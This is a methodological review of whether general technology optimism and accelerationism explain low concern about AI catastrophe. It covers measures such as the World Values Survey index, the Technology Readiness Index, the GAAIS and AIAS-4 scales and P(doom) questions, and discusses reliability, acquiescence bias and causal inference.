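# General technology optimism, accelerationism and low concern about AI risk

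## What the claim says and what would count as evidence for it

Technology optimism is the belief that science and technology in general make life, or the world, better. Pollsters find it among ordinary people in many countries, and some founders and investors have built a worldview on it. One explanation of the current disagreement over AI is that a stable disposition in favour of technology leads people to dismiss the possibility of an AI catastrophe, meaning human extinction, a permanent loss of human control, or mass death caused by AI.

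Experts disagree widely about the risk from AI. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while fellow computer scientist Yann LeCun considers it effectively zero, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). In December 2024, AI Impacts, a group that has polled AI researchers since 2016, asked them how likely AI was to cause extinction or a similarly lasting and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%, though only about a tenth of those invited replied, as the Hungarian news site Portfolio reported in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). When people with similar training disagree this much about the same technology, temperament can seem like the explanation.

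In *‘Techno-Optimism’ is Not Something You Should Believe In*, Bhalla and Robinson (2023) described techno-optimism as a blind faith that breeds indifference to human suffering. This is a causal claim, and it is broader than the claim about AI catastrophe.

Accelerationism is the view that technological development, including AI, should go faster and that slowing it down is harmful. Its best-known form is effective accelerationism, or e/acc. Tech Policy Press' *The Age of AI Anxiety and the Hope of Democratic Resistance* uses the investor Marc Andreessen, author of *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, as its example of an accelerationist.

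Progress studies, a movement named in 2019, examines what causes scientific, technological and economic progress and how to get more of it. Its background includes the economist Tyler Cowen's 2011 argument that America had used up its easy gains and begun to stagnate, which *It's So Over, We're So Back* recounts in American Affairs.

### What makes someone a technology optimist

In its everyday sense, technology optimism is a modest claim. The textbook chapter *A Critical Attitude to Technology*, from Oxford University Press, describes the optimist as someone who admits that some technologies turned out badly but holds that modern technology as a whole has brought enormous benefits, and that new inventions can solve many of society's problems. A person can therefore think well of vaccines, dams and semiconductors and consistently count AI among the exceptions.

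The philosopher John Danaher gave a stricter definition in his 2022 analysis of techno-optimism. His optimist believes that technology does much to make the good prevail over the bad overall. He rejected the weaker "improvement account", which requires only the belief that technology makes things better. Ordinary usage favours the weaker account, however. Someone who firmly expects technology to make the world much better sounds like an optimist, even if we don't know whether she thinks the world will then be good on balance.

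The improvement account leaves out risk. A refined version includes every outcome that a person thinks possible, how likely she thinks it is, and how good or bad it would be. She is an optimist about a technology if, taking all these outcomes together, its arrival is preferable to the status quo. Suppose she gives some technology an 80% chance of doing net good and a 20% chance of wiping out humankind. She expects it to turn out well, but she is still a pessimist about it on the refined account.

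That verdict makes sense philosophically but creates a problem for survey research. If optimism about AI already requires a small enough probability of extinction, then "optimists about AI worry less about extinction" is close to true by definition, and no poll could test it. A test needs one set of questions about technology in general and another about catastrophe. Even then, the answers may not be independent, because a respondent who thinks AI may kill everyone could rate technology as a whole lower for that reason alone.

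### A disposition or an opinion about one technology

A disposition is a tendency that is stable over time and appears across many objects, in this case many technologies. A dislike of facial recognition is an attitude to one object. Establishing a disposition takes much more work than establishing an attitude, and psychologists have a model of how to do it.

Hepler and Albarracín (2013), in *Attitudes Without Objects*, wanted to know whether some people simply like things more than others do, so that a person's feelings about architecture would carry information about her feelings on health care. Fifty people rated 200 unrelated things. The authors kept 100 of them, spread evenly from disliked to liked, and had 571 undergraduates rate those. Ninety-two of the 100 lined up in the same direction on a single common component. The authors did not take this as proof, since people who tick high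 numbers whatever the question would produce the same pattern. So they also retested people, added reverse-scored items, and checked whether the resulting 16-item scale predicted attitudes to unfamiliar things once they had allowed for the standard personality traits and for optimism about life. It did. (Facebook and Mac computers were among the eight items that ran the other way, so a general liking for things need not extend to the products of the technology industry.)

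A pro-technology disposition would have to pass similar tests, and some scholars doubt that it would. The psychologist Norbert Schwarz, in *Attitude Construction*, argued that people form evaluations on the spot to suit their situation, and that psychology can explain its main findings about attitudes without assuming enduring dispositions. Johanna Ahola-Launonen, a research fellow at Aalto University in Finland, distinguishes twelve variants of techno-optimism and techno-pessimism. In Aalto University's *What counts as rational in debates about technology is political*, she argues that these variants are not personality types and that they overlap, shift with context and coexist in the same person. Neither a typology nor a single survey can show how stable people's attitudes are, because that requires asking the same people more than once.

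### Why large benefits do not imply small dangers

Even if the disposition exists, someone who has it need not think catastrophe unlikely. If a hugely beneficial outcome and a catastrophe exclude each other, their probabilities only have to add up to 100% or less. A person may give 70% to a golden age, 20% to catastrophe and 10% to something in between. Even someone 90% sure of a golden age could give the remaining 10% to catastrophe, which is the probability the median researcher in the AI Impacts survey gave to the worst outcomes.

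The size of a benefit is separate from its probability. Estimates of AI's benefits and harms may well rise together. A system that can design new medicines may also be able to design new pathogens, so someone who comes to think AI is more powerful has reason to raise both estimates.

All four combinations of expected benefit and expected danger therefore make sense, and each has a plausible holder.

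| | Low expected danger | High expected danger |
|---|---|---|
| High expected benefit | Marc Andreessen, for whom building AI is a moral imperative | An AI researcher who gives real weight to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes |
| Low expected benefit | A sceptic who takes AI for an overrated but ordinary tool | Roman Yampolskiy, whose 99% leaves almost no room for a good outcome |

Many people think AI's potential benefits and dangers are both high, a combination that the claim makes look odd. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that most of the 2,778 researchers who answered the 2023 AI Impacts survey put some weight on both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Some people who build AI think the danger is high. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%,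 as the L.A. Times reported in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The essay *Techno-humanism is techno-optimism for the 21st century* reaches the same position from the optimists' side. It credits Andreessen's manifesto with getting many things right but argues that the growing power of technology has made the simple form of techno-optimism outdated.

Ordinary people also mix hope and worry, at least about AI's more immediate effects. In a British survey, *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), 77.3% agreed that they felt enthusiastic about the possible benefits of AI chatbots and 69.6% that they felt worried about the potential risks, so at least 46.9% must have agreed with both. American adults also saw both risks and benefits in AI when the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 of them in October 2025. Neither result concerns extinction, and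 people who worry about a chatbot's risks may be thinking of wrong answers or lost privacy. Most of the evidence on the subject has the same limitation. Pollsters have usually measured a general AI evaluation, meaning whether a person thinks AI is good or bad, or whether its benefits or its risks are greater. They have much less often measured catastrophe concern, meaning how likely, worrying or urgent a person judges an AI catastrophe to be.

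### Four readings of the claim

The claim that "technology optimists dismiss AI catastrophe because they are optimists" can mean four things. Optimists may be less concerned on average (association). Knowing that someone is an optimist may improve a prediction of her concern that already uses her age, gender, education and party (incremental prediction). A single disposition may govern her views of nuclear power, gene editing and AI (generality). Or optimism may produce the low concern (causation). A researcher can establish an association with one decent survey. Establishing causation is much harder, but commentators often infer it from an association.

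Association is measured by the correlation coefficient, *r*, which runs from −1 to 1. At 1 two measures rise together in a perfect straight line, at −1 one falls in a straight line as the other rises, and at 0 they have no straight-line relation. Squaring *r* gives the share of variation the two measures have in common. In *Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence in Nursing and Associated Factors*, an online survey of Chinese nurses, technophobia correlated with negative attitudes to AI at 0.35, so the two shared about an eighth of their variation. This is a clear relation, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained. Positive and negative attitudes to AI correlated at only −0.15, or about 2% in common, so a nurse's enthusiasm was a poor guide to their misgivings. The nurses were a convenience sample and their attitudes concerned AI in nursing, so these figures illustrate how to read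 a correlation but are not evidence about concern over AI catastrophe.

Researchers usually express the size of a difference in standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how far people typically lie from the average. When Hepler and Albarracín's first fifty participants rated things from 1 to 7, each person's average rating was calculated, and these averages had a mean of 4.41 and a standard deviation of 0.69. If such scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people fall between 3.7 and 5.1. A regression coefficient gives the difference in an outcome that goes with a one-unit difference in a predictor. If worry runs from 0 to 100 and optimism has a coefficient of −4 per standard deviation, people who are one standard deviation more optimistic will be four points less worried on average.

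*Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) used World Values Survey data from 24 countries to compare people a standard deviation apart within their own country. Respondents chose whether AI is good or bad for humanity, which is a general evaluation of AI. When an outcome has two options, the coefficient refers to odds, and researchers generally convert it to percentage points so that readers can judge its size.

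Testing for incremental prediction requires statistical control. Young men may be both fonder of technology and calmer about AI, in which case a raw correlation partly reflects age and gender. A regression with controls estimates the difference that remains between people who are alike on those characteristics. The British survey's model predicted opinions on whether AI will do more harm than good from regular use, age, gender, education and political orientation. Checking whether adding a technology optimism score improves the model's predictions would test this reading for general AI evaluation. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) came closer to such a test, using a large survey of American adults about particular outcomes of AI. The variables associated with concern included trust in science, experience with a chatbot, and whether a person favours unrestricted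 innovation or the precautionary principle, the rule that a technology should not go ahead until its dangers are reasonably understood.

Adding controls can also give misleading results. If optimism leads people to use chatbots more, holding chatbot use constant removes part of the relation under study.

Testing whether optimism about technology is general requires asking the same people about several technologies. In *Who Is Skeptical About Scientific Innovation?*, Većkalov and colleagues (2023) compared attitudes to AI, nanotechnology and human gene editing in two Dutch samples totalling 614 people. Spirituality predicted scepticism about all three, while religiosity consistently predicted scepticism only about gene editing. A general optimism about technology should likewise predict attitudes to several technologies. If it predicted only views of AI, it would be sensible to conclude that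 the questions had measured an opinion about AI instead.

None of this establishes causation. Flanders and Nungsari found that optimism about science and technology was the strongest predictor of judging AI good for humanity, but they call their analysis descriptive rather than causal. Hepler and Albarracín likewise explain in a footnote that by "prediction" they mean a statistical relation, not an influence. Being impressed by AI could make people warmer about technology in general, or something else, such as trust in institutions, could influence views of both AI and technology.

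Surveys that follow the same people for years can show which opinion changed first. An experiment could give better evidence by randomly assigning participants to read material meant to raise or lower their optimism about technology, without mentioning AI, and then asking them how likely they think an AI catastrophe is.

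## How to measure general technology optimism

Researchers already have several measures of how people feel about technology in general. Political scientists built theirs to compare countries, marketing researchers to find out who would adopt new products, and some psychologists to study whether science can do for nonbelievers what religion does for believers. Nobody designed these measures to explain views of AI catastrophe. This is partly an advantage, because testing whether general technology optimism explains those views requires a measure with no questions about AI.

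### One question or three

The simplest measure is a single question in the World Values Survey, which uses the same questionnaire to interview representative samples in dozens of countries. Respondents say whether, all things considered, the world is "better off, or worse off, because of science and technology", and their score is the number they choose from 1 (a lot worse off) to 10 (a lot better off).

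This question comes close to the everyday meaning of technology optimism, but it leaves a good deal out. It combines science and technology, so a respondent who admires physics and dislikes smartphones has to average the two views. Respondents also judge mainly the record so far, so someone who thinks that technology has been very good for two centuries and that the next invention may kill everybody can consistently answer 10. That would be a defect for many purposes, but it is useful here because fear of a future catastrophe need not lower the score.

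The other weakness of a single question is noise. Misreading it or being in a bad mood can distort a respondent's score, whereas errors on several questions partly cancel out. *The Public Face of Science Across the World* (Nisbet and Nisbet, 2019), a report for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, therefore averages the question with two others from the same survey. For these two, respondents rated from 1 to 10 how much they agreed that "science and technology are making our lives healthier, easier, and more comfortable" and that science and technology will bring "more opportunities for the next generation". The data cover 81,000 people in 54 countries, interviewed between 2010 and 2014. Americans averaged 7.2 on the resulting index of scientific optimism, with a standard deviation of 1.7.

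Researchers usually judge such an index by its internal consistency, meaning how closely the answers to its questions go together. The standard statistic is Cronbach's alpha. If the questions have about the same spread, it is

α = k·r̄ / (1 + (k − 1)·r̄)

where k is the number of questions and r̄ is the average correlation between them. Alpha normally lies between 0 and 1, and many researchers want at least 0.7. The three optimism questions have an alpha of 0.74, which implies an average correlation of about 0.49. Alpha rises with the number of questions as well as with their agreement, so a long scale can reach a high value even if its items have only a loose connection.

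The three-question index is more reliable, but its question about the next generation is a forecast. A respondent who expects AI to end civilisation within thirty years can hardly agree with it, so her concern about AI would lower her technology optimism score. A careful analyst would calculate the results with the index and again with the better-off question alone.

Nisbet and Nisbet scored every "don't know" and every refusal as 5.5, the midpoint of the scale. This keeps those people in the sample, but it makes someone with no opinion look the same as someone with carefully balanced views.

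*Structure of Social Attitudes to Science and Technology* (Savelkaeva, Poliakova and Fursov, 2015) provides some independent support for choosing these three questions. It tested eight questions from the previous wave of the survey for invariance, which roughly means that the questions relate to each other in the same way in every country. Without invariance, a difference between two national averages may only reflect a difference in how people understood the words. Only these three questions passed. Savelkaeva and her colleagues acknowledge that the resulting index misses parts of what people think about science and technology, which they attribute to inadequate questions in the survey.

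### Optimism and reservations

People can be both grateful for technology and uneasy about it, so many researchers measure optimism and reservations separately, without assuming how the two are related. Nisbet and Nisbet built their reservations index from three further statements in the World Values Survey: that science undermines people's sense of right and wrong, that people rely too heavily on science and too little on faith, and that the respondent has no need to know about science in everyday life. The scale again runs from 1 to 10, and the American mean was 5.0, with a standard deviation of 2.1.

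Scoring optimism and reservations separately shows differences that a single score would hide. South Africans and Americans had the same average optimism score, 7.2, but South Africans had the highest average reservations score of the 54 countries, 6.5. The Dutch averaged 7.3 on optimism and had the lowest reservations score, 4.0. Across the sample, the two indices correlated only weakly. Earlier research in the United States had found that more optimistic people tend to have fewer reservations.

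A survey by the BBVA Foundation, a Spanish research funder, shows a similar pattern with longer scales. In 2011, interviewers questioned about 1,500 people in each of eleven countries. Seven statements measured optimism (among them "Science is the motor of progress") and eleven measured reservations (among them "Science makes our way of life change too fast"). Both scores ran from 0 to 60. Poles had the strongest reservations, at 31.5, but came third for optimism, at 38.9. The British were the least optimistic, at 34.1, though their reservations were below those of most other countries. These gaps are small, and the foundation saw no marked differences between countries, but the results are hard to explain if optimism and pessimism are opposite ends of a single scale.

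High scores for both optimism and reservations may also reflect agreement bias, or acquiescence. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads out, out of politeness or to get through the questionnaire. Someone who gives 8 to every statement scores high on both measures, so she looks ambivalent even if she isn't. If this tendency is more common in some countries than in others, it will produce national averages like Poland's. It also inflates alpha, because a tendency to agree makes people's answers correlate regardless of the statements' content.

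The usual way to correct for people's tendency to agree with statements is to mix statements that point in opposite directions and reverse the scores of one set. Another is to have people choose between two answers, like "better off" and "worse off", instead of agreeing or disagreeing. Many scales use neither method. Hartman, Dieckmann and colleagues (2017), in *Modeling Attitudes Toward Science*, wrote 41 candidate statements for a scale of the credibility of science, all negative, and got an alpha of 0.99. The six they kept had an alpha of 0.95. These alphas show that people answered consistently, but not how much of that consistency came from their views about science.

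The three statements in Nisbet and Nisbet's reservations index are only weakly related. The index has an alpha of 0.55, which implies an average correlation of about 0.29 between them, and it would need about seven such statements to match the reliability of the optimism index. Nisbet and Nisbet suspect that the statements do not work as well in non-Western countries or non-Christian cultures. The wording is probably part of the problem, since the statement about faith combines attitudes to faith and to science in one answer. A devout engineer who loves technology may agree that people need more faith, and her answer would count as a reservation about science. Hartman and colleagues make the same criticism of a near-identical item in the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll, and cite a science-attitude scale from that survey with an alpha of only 0.60.

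Low reliability does more than make individual scores fuzzy. It shrinks every correlation in which the scale takes part. The classic formula is

observed *r* = true *r* × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

If the true correlation of catastrophe concern is −0.40 with optimism and +0.40 with reservations, and concern is measured with a reliability of 0.80, unreliable measurement will shrink both correlations. Using alpha as the estimate of reliability (0.74 for the optimism index and 0.55 for the reservations index), a researcher would observe about −0.31 for optimism and +0.27 for reservations. She might then conclude that optimism matters more, when the correlations differ in size only because the reservations index is less reliable.

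### The Eurobarometer index

The European Commission's Eurobarometer surveys measure attitudes to individual technologies rather than to technology as a whole. Interviewers read out a list of technologies, and respondents say whether each one will improve our way of life over the next twenty years, have no effect, or make things worse. The researchers who used these questions most were mainly interested in biotechnology. *Europeans and biotechnology in 2010* (Gaskell, Stares and colleagues, 2010) analysed one of the surveys for the Commission.

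The optimism index condenses the answers for one technology into one number. Its usual form is

index = (% improve − % make worse) / (% improve + % make worse + % no effect)

The index excludes people who don't know. It runs from −1, if everyone with an opinion expects harm, to +1, if they all expect improvement. If 50% of a country expect a technology to improve life, 20% expect it to make things worse, 20% expect no effect and 10% don't know, the index is (50 − 20) / 90, or 0.33. Leaving the "no effect" group out of the denominator would give 30 / 70, or 0.43, so two published figures are comparable only if both include that group or both leave it out.

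A country where a third of people expect improvement and everyone else expects no effect also scores 0.33. Nobody there is worried, whereas one person in five is worried in the first country. The index is therefore a poor guide to how many people fear a technology, and it doesn't measure how bad they think the harm would be. Because it is calculated for a whole population, it also cannot show whether the people who are optimistic about technology are the ones who are calm about AI.

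A researcher who has each respondent's answers about a range of technologies can use them to measure general technology optimism. She counts the technologies the respondent expects to improve life and subtracts the number he expects to make things worse, leaving out AI. Hepler and Albarracín used this method to measure how much people like things in general, and it captures a disposition better than any single question does. However, the result depends on which technologies are on the list. Solar panels and vaccines appeal to different people than nuclear power and genetically modified food do, so a short list can easily end up measuring political outlook.

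In *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2022) asked American respondents to rate genetically modified foods, nuclear power, coal-burning power plants, vaccines and synthetic biology on a five-point scale, from risks significantly outweighing benefits to benefits significantly outweighing risks. They are better known for the same survey's techno-skepticism scale.

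### Scales for sceptics and for consumers

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues define techno-skepticism as a combination of discomfort with new technology, cynicism about the people who develop it, and opposition to using it to solve social problems. They measure it by asking respondents how far they agree with four statements. Two are that new technologies are "more about making profits" than about improving lives, and that technology "has become dangerous and unmanageable". The other two are "I feel uncomfortable about new technologies" and "I am worried about where all this technology is leading".

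The score is an estimate of a latent factor, a hidden quantity that accounts for the correlations between the four answers. Unlike a simple sum, it gives more weight to the statements most closely related to that factor. It is standardised, so a score of 1 means one standard deviation above the average. The paper describes its reliability as satisfactory.

All four statements are sceptical, so the scale is open to agreement bias. If the researcher also measures concern about AI by agreement with statements such as "AI could threaten humanity", people who agree with everything will score high on both, and scepticism will seem to predict concern better than it does. If the scale used optimistic statements instead, the same people would look both optimistic and worried, and a real negative relation between optimism and concern would look weaker than it is. A finding that scepticism predicts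 concern more strongly than optimism does could therefore arise from the wording alone.

A low score is also ambiguous. Someone who rejects all four statements isn't worried about technology but may not expect much good from it either. The statement about profits can mislead too, since many people believe that companies improve lives while pursuing profits.

The most serious difficulty is the statement about worrying "where all this technology is leading". A respondent who is very worried about superintelligent AI will agree with it strongly, and she may well agree that technology has become unmanageable. Her answers then express her concern about AI instead of a general attitude to technology. Suppose that three of the four statements are uncorrelated with concern about AI, that the fourth correlates with it at 0.6 because people have AI in mind when they answer, and that the statements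 correlate with one another at 0.4. The sum of the four will correlate with concern about AI at 0.6/√(4 + 12 × 0.4), or about 0.20. A researcher could publish that correlation as evidence of a general disposition, even though it comes entirely from one statement.

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues took some care over this, putting the general statements in the first part of the questionnaire, before they defined AI or asked for opinions about it. They also assumed in their statistical model that views of AI were not yet prominent enough in public debate to change people's broader values. That was reasonable in the spring of 2021, when they ran the survey, but it is much harder to defend for a survey in 2026, when AI may be the first thing that "all this technology" brings to mind. Anyone who uses the scale now should at least repeat the analysis without the suspect statements.

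The Technology Readiness Index comes from research on customer service, where firms wanted to know which customers would accept new ways of doing things. It measures how inclined a person is to use new technologies for their own purposes at home and at work. The original version, published in 2000, had 36 items, and version 2.0 has 16, four for each of its four dimensions. Optimism and innovativeness raise readiness, while discomfort and insecurity lower it. Optimism includes statements such as "New technologies contribute to a better quality of life", and innovativeness is the tendency to be among the first to try things. Discomfort is feeling overwhelmed by technology and not in control of it, and insecurity is distrust of technology and doubt that it will work properly. Respondents rate their agreement on a five-point scale. For the overall score, researchers average each dimension, reverse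 discomfort and insecurity so that a 5 becomes a 1, and take the mean of the four.

Its developers found the index reliable and useful for sorting customers into types. A team that translated it for use in Brazil also found it reliable, but the Brazilian answers did not fall into the four expected dimensions. The larger problem for studying AI risk is that most of the index concerns the respondent's own use of technology, which may not match what they expect technology to do to the world. For example, a programmer with a house full of gadgets may think that AI will probably kill him. The optimism dimension alone is better suited to testing the claim than the overall score.

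### Belief in progress and belief in science

Psychologists have studied belief in progress, the idea that humanity advances over time. *Attitudes Towards Science* (Rutjens, Heine and colleagues, 2018) reviews a series of experiments on this belief and separates social and moral progress from scientific and technological progress. The experimenters used several measures rather than one standard scale: direct measures of belief, how defensively participants reacted to an essay that called progress an illusion, and how willing they were to invest in future-oriented fields such as nanotechnology and stem cell research. Stavrova, Ehlebracht and Fetchenhauer (2016), in *Belief in scientific-technological progress and life satisfaction*, examined how belief in scientific and technological progress relates to happiness, first in a Dutch national sample and then in 72 countries.

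The distinction between the two kinds of progress matters for AI. Many people who fear an AI catastrophe believe firmly in technological progress. They are afraid because they expect machines to become far more capable and doubt that human wisdom and institutions will keep pace. A questionnaire that combines both kinds of progress into one score would place these people in the middle, alongside people who have never thought about the matter. A question about whether technology is advancing, with no mention of whether the advance is good, would count them as strong believers in progress.

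The Belief in Science Scale is an even less direct measure of technology optimism. *An Evaluation of the Belief in Science Scale* (Dagnall, Denovan and colleagues, 2019) describes it as a measure of how far a person values science as a superior source of knowledge. Respondents rate ten statements, such as "We can only rationally believe in what is scientifically provable", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree), for a total score between 10 and 60. By the usual standards it is the best of these instruments. In the paper's sample of 686 people, one factor accounted for 56% of the variation in the answers, and the scale's reliability was 0.91 on omega, a statistic similar to alpha.

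But the scale's high reliability doesn't show that it measures technology optimism. In earlier research, scores correlated at −0.71 with traditional religious beliefs and at −0.63 with New Age ones, so the scale largely measures how secular someone is. None of its items concern whether the products of science do good. A physicist who trusts only what experiments can establish, and who concludes from the evidence that AI is extremely dangerous, could score 60. Finding no relation between belief in science and concern about AI would therefore neither support nor weaken the claim about technology optimists.

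### One respondent scored three ways

A hypothetical electrical engineer in Ohio credits technology with most of what has improved in the past century, replaces her phone only when it breaks, and has become worried about AI over the last two years. She fills in three of the questionnaires. For simplicity, the techno-skepticism statements in this example have five-point answers, and their plain average replaces the latent factor.

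| Instrument | Her answers | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey optimism index (1–10) | Healthier and easier lives 9, next generation 7, world better off 9 | 8.3 | Optimist: about two thirds of a standard deviation above the American mean |
| Technology Readiness Index 2.0 (1–5) | Optimism 4, innovativeness 2, discomfort 2, insecurity 4 | 3.0 | Neither: exactly at the midpoint |
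| Techno-skepticism (1–5) | Profits 4, where technology is leading 5, dangerous and unmanageable 4, uncomfortable 1 | 3.5 | Sceptic: above the midpoint |

Her answers are consistent with each other. Her readiness score is middling because she is a late adopter. Her scepticism comes mostly from the two statements that could be about AI, and without them her average falls below the midpoint, to 2.5. A study using the first instrument would record her as an optimist who worries about AI, which is evidence against the claim, while a study using the third would record her as a sceptic who worries about AI, which is evidence for it.

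Whether she counts as an optimist also depends on whom she is compared with. The average in Uzbekistan on the World Values Survey index was 8.8, so the same answers would make her slightly less optimistic than the average person there. No national average in the survey was below 6.5, so the people of most countries count as optimists if the dividing line is the midpoint of the scale. Keeping the whole range of scores is generally better than sorting people into optimists and sceptics.

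Researchers have so many measures to choose from that they can find one to support almost any conclusion, and the best protection is to choose before seeing the data. For the claim about AI catastrophe, a sensible choice would be the better-off question, several more statements about technology's effects on society, half favourable and half unfavourable, and ratings of half a dozen technologies other than AI. These questions should come before any mention of AI. Researchers should score optimism and reservations separately, at least until the data show that they are two ends of one scale.

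### Whether the answers are stable

Every reliability figure given so far comes from people who answered a questionnaire once, so it shows only that each person's answers were consistent with one another at that time. If technology optimism is a disposition, the people who scored highest the first time should still score near the top a year later. Checking this requires questioning the same people again, through a retest or a panel survey.

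The large international surveys draw a new sample for each round, so they can show whether a population's average optimism changes, but not whether individuals change their minds. Europeans' optimism about computers and solar energy stayed high from 1991 to 2005, while their optimism about biotechnology fell steeply until 1999 and then recovered. Even when the average stays the same, many people may have changed their minds. If 60% of people are optimists in both years, a third of the original optimists could have become pessimists while an equal number of pessimists became optimists.

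Experiments give a reason for doubt, because the belief in progress that people express can change with their situation. Rutjens and colleagues found that participants expressed a stronger belief in moral and technological progress after recalling a situation they couldn't control. Aeroplane passengers in flight, who have little control, also expressed a stronger belief in progress, and reminders of death made people defend the idea more strongly. Dagnall and colleagues describe a similar result for belief in science, on which rowers about to compete scored higher than rowers in training, though this may be because a race makes athletes think about equipment and training plans.

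These results show that circumstances can shift the answers, but they don't rule out a stable underlying disposition. Similarly, blood pressure rises in most people before an examination, though those whose readings were highest to begin with will usually still have the highest. The experiments also suggest a possible problem for surveys about AI. If a feeling of lost control strengthens belief in progress, people who feel that AI is slipping out of human control might temporarily score higher on that belief. A survey taken at such a time would understate any tendency of optimists to worry less.

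The most useful panel study would have measured people's general technology optimism before chatbots became widely known at the end of 2022, then surveyed the same people again. If the earlier scores predicted how worried people are about AI now, current fears could not have caused the link by influencing those scores. If people's general optimism had instead fallen as their worry about AI grew, it would look less like a stable disposition and more like a reaction to whatever technology is newest.

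## How to measure concern about AI catastrophe

Testing the claim also requires measuring how concerned people are about an AI catastrophe, and the choice of measure can decide the result. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) drew on a database of about 1,800 questions about AI from 218 studies dating from 2014 to 2023. They concluded that researchers make too little use of validated measures, and warned that answers depend heavily on the question's framing, the sample and the timing. A person's overall opinion of AI is a poor guide to whether they think it might kill everybody.

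### General attitude scales

The General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale, or GAAIS, has 20 statements and gives each respondent two scores, one for the positive statements and one for the negative. The positive statements are about how useful and exciting people find AI. The negative ones include "I think Artificial Intelligence is dangerous" and "Artificial Intelligence might take control of people", but also "I think artificially intelligent systems make many errors". People can agree with the last of these because they have used a bad customer-service chatbot, even if they have no concern about catastrophe.

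Schepman and Rodway (2022), in *The General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS)*, confirmed that the positive and negative statements form separate groups. They also found that people who distrust corporations had more negative attitudes to AI overall, so an unfavourable score may partly reflect distrust of corporations. A high score is favourable to AI on both parts of the scale, so a high score on the negative part means few misgivings. An analyst who overlooks this will report the relation between optimism and concern with the wrong sign. Schepman and Rodway (2026), in *Validation of the Short General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale*, cut the scale to ten statements using data from 1,406 British participants, and kept the two scores separate.

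The four-item AIAS-4 has no statement about danger because its developer removed the only one. In *Development and validation of the AI Attitude Scale (AIAS-4)*, Grassini asked 230 British adults to rate five statements from 1 to 10. Four were favourable: AI will improve my life, AI will improve my work, I will use AI in the future, and AI is positive for humanity. The fifth was "I think AI technology is a threat to humans". The favourable statements correlated with one another at 0.63 to 0.77, but the threat statement, reverse-scored, correlated with them at only 0.15 to 0.34. Removing it raised Cronbach's alpha from 0.83 to 0.90. Grassini suggested that the threat statement might measure fear of AI rather than a general attitude.

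Dropping it was a reasonable way to build a consistent scale, but it makes the AIAS-4 a bad measure of catastrophe concern. The four-statement score correlated at 0.48 with favourable attitudes to technology in general. The published correlations imply that the threat statement correlates with the same score at only about 0.25. If attitudes to technology were related to the threat statement only through people's general opinion of AI, the expected correlation would be

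0.48 × 0.25 = 0.12

The first figure means that the two measures share 23% of their variation, and the second that they share about 1%. A researcher could therefore find a fairly strong relation or almost none in the same people, depending on which statements she kept. Part of the gap is an artefact, because one statement is noisier than four and agreement bias weakens the correlations of the only statement worded in the opposite direction. The introduction may also have affected the answers, because it described virtual assistants, film recommendations and grammar checkers, which are unlikely to make people think of human extinction.

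An older five-item scale, the ATAI, includes the statement "Artificial intelligence will destroy humankind". Grassini considered this too extreme for measuring general attitudes, but it is much closer to the subject of this section than any item in the AIAS-4. But the ATAI's fear score combines it with a statement about job losses. The word "will" is also a problem, because a person who thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will destroy humankind ought to disagree with the statement, and a researcher would then count that person as unconcerned.

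The Artificial Intelligence Attitudes Inventory shows that favourable and unfavourable opinions of AI can be only weakly related. Its developers gave 96 candidate statements to 604 American adults in January 2024 and first tried to build a single scale. Removing the statements that fitted worst eliminated every negative one. They then built separate positive and negative subscales of eight items each, which correlated at only −0.29 and so shared about 8% of their variation. People with more education scored higher on the positive subscale but did not score differently on the negative one. Whether a study finds a link between education and views of AI therefore depends on which subscale it uses, and the same could be true of technology optimism.

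Even the negative subscale mostly covers concerns other than catastrophe, such as privacy, misinformation and people spending less time with each other. The item closest to catastrophe is "I am concerned that AI will harm humanity and society", but a teacher who thinks chatbots are ruining her pupils' essays could agree with that.

Not everyone accepts that favourable and unfavourable attitudes are separate. *Attitudes Towards AI* (2024) presents a 12-item questionnaire that gives each person one score, from negative to positive. Agreement bias could explain some of the apparent separation. But settling that dispute would not do much to help measure concern about catastrophe, because a single score would still combine a person's view of catastrophe with their views of everything else AI does.

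A newer measure, "AI pessimism aversion", is meant to capture an overly optimistic view of AI's benefits that neglects its potential dangers. *On pessimism aversion in the context of artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that in an international sample of 543 people it overlapped strongly with single questions about positive and negative attitudes to AI, so it may be little more than another measure of whether people like AI. It was also largely unrelated to risk aversion, which surprised the researchers. A more serious problem is that calling a view "overly" optimistic presupposes that the dangers are large. Someone who has studied the arguments about extinction and found them weak isn't neglecting anything, and a questionnaire about attitudes can't easily distinguish her from someone who has never thought about them.

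People can like AI and still think it dangerous. *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?* reports that, in a Serbian sample, women with more favourable attitudes to AI were more likely to see ChatGPT as a danger to humanity. It suggests this is because enthusiasts know more about the risks. The result held in only one subgroup, so it may well be chance. But Dreksler and colleagues describe a similar pattern across the wider literature, in which people who understand AI better are often more optimistic about it yet can be more concerned about certain risks.

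### Asking for a probability

The most direct approach is to ask people how likely they think a catastrophe is. AI researchers call this number P(doom). *Assessing Student Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence across Engineering Education* (2025) describes a survey in which students read Wikipedia's definition of P(doom), the probability of "catastrophic outcomes" from AI. They rated how important it was to consider P(doom) when using or developing AI, and could then give their own estimate from 0 to 100. While 862 students rated its importance, only 664 gave an estimate, nearly a quarter fewer.

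The estimates split sharply between low and high, so an average describes the group badly. If half the students said 10% and half said 90%, the mean would be 50%, even though no student gave that estimate. The low and high groups differed in socioeconomic status, but estimates had no significant relation to gender, department or degree. Because the respondents were engineering students, the results are weak evidence about the general public.

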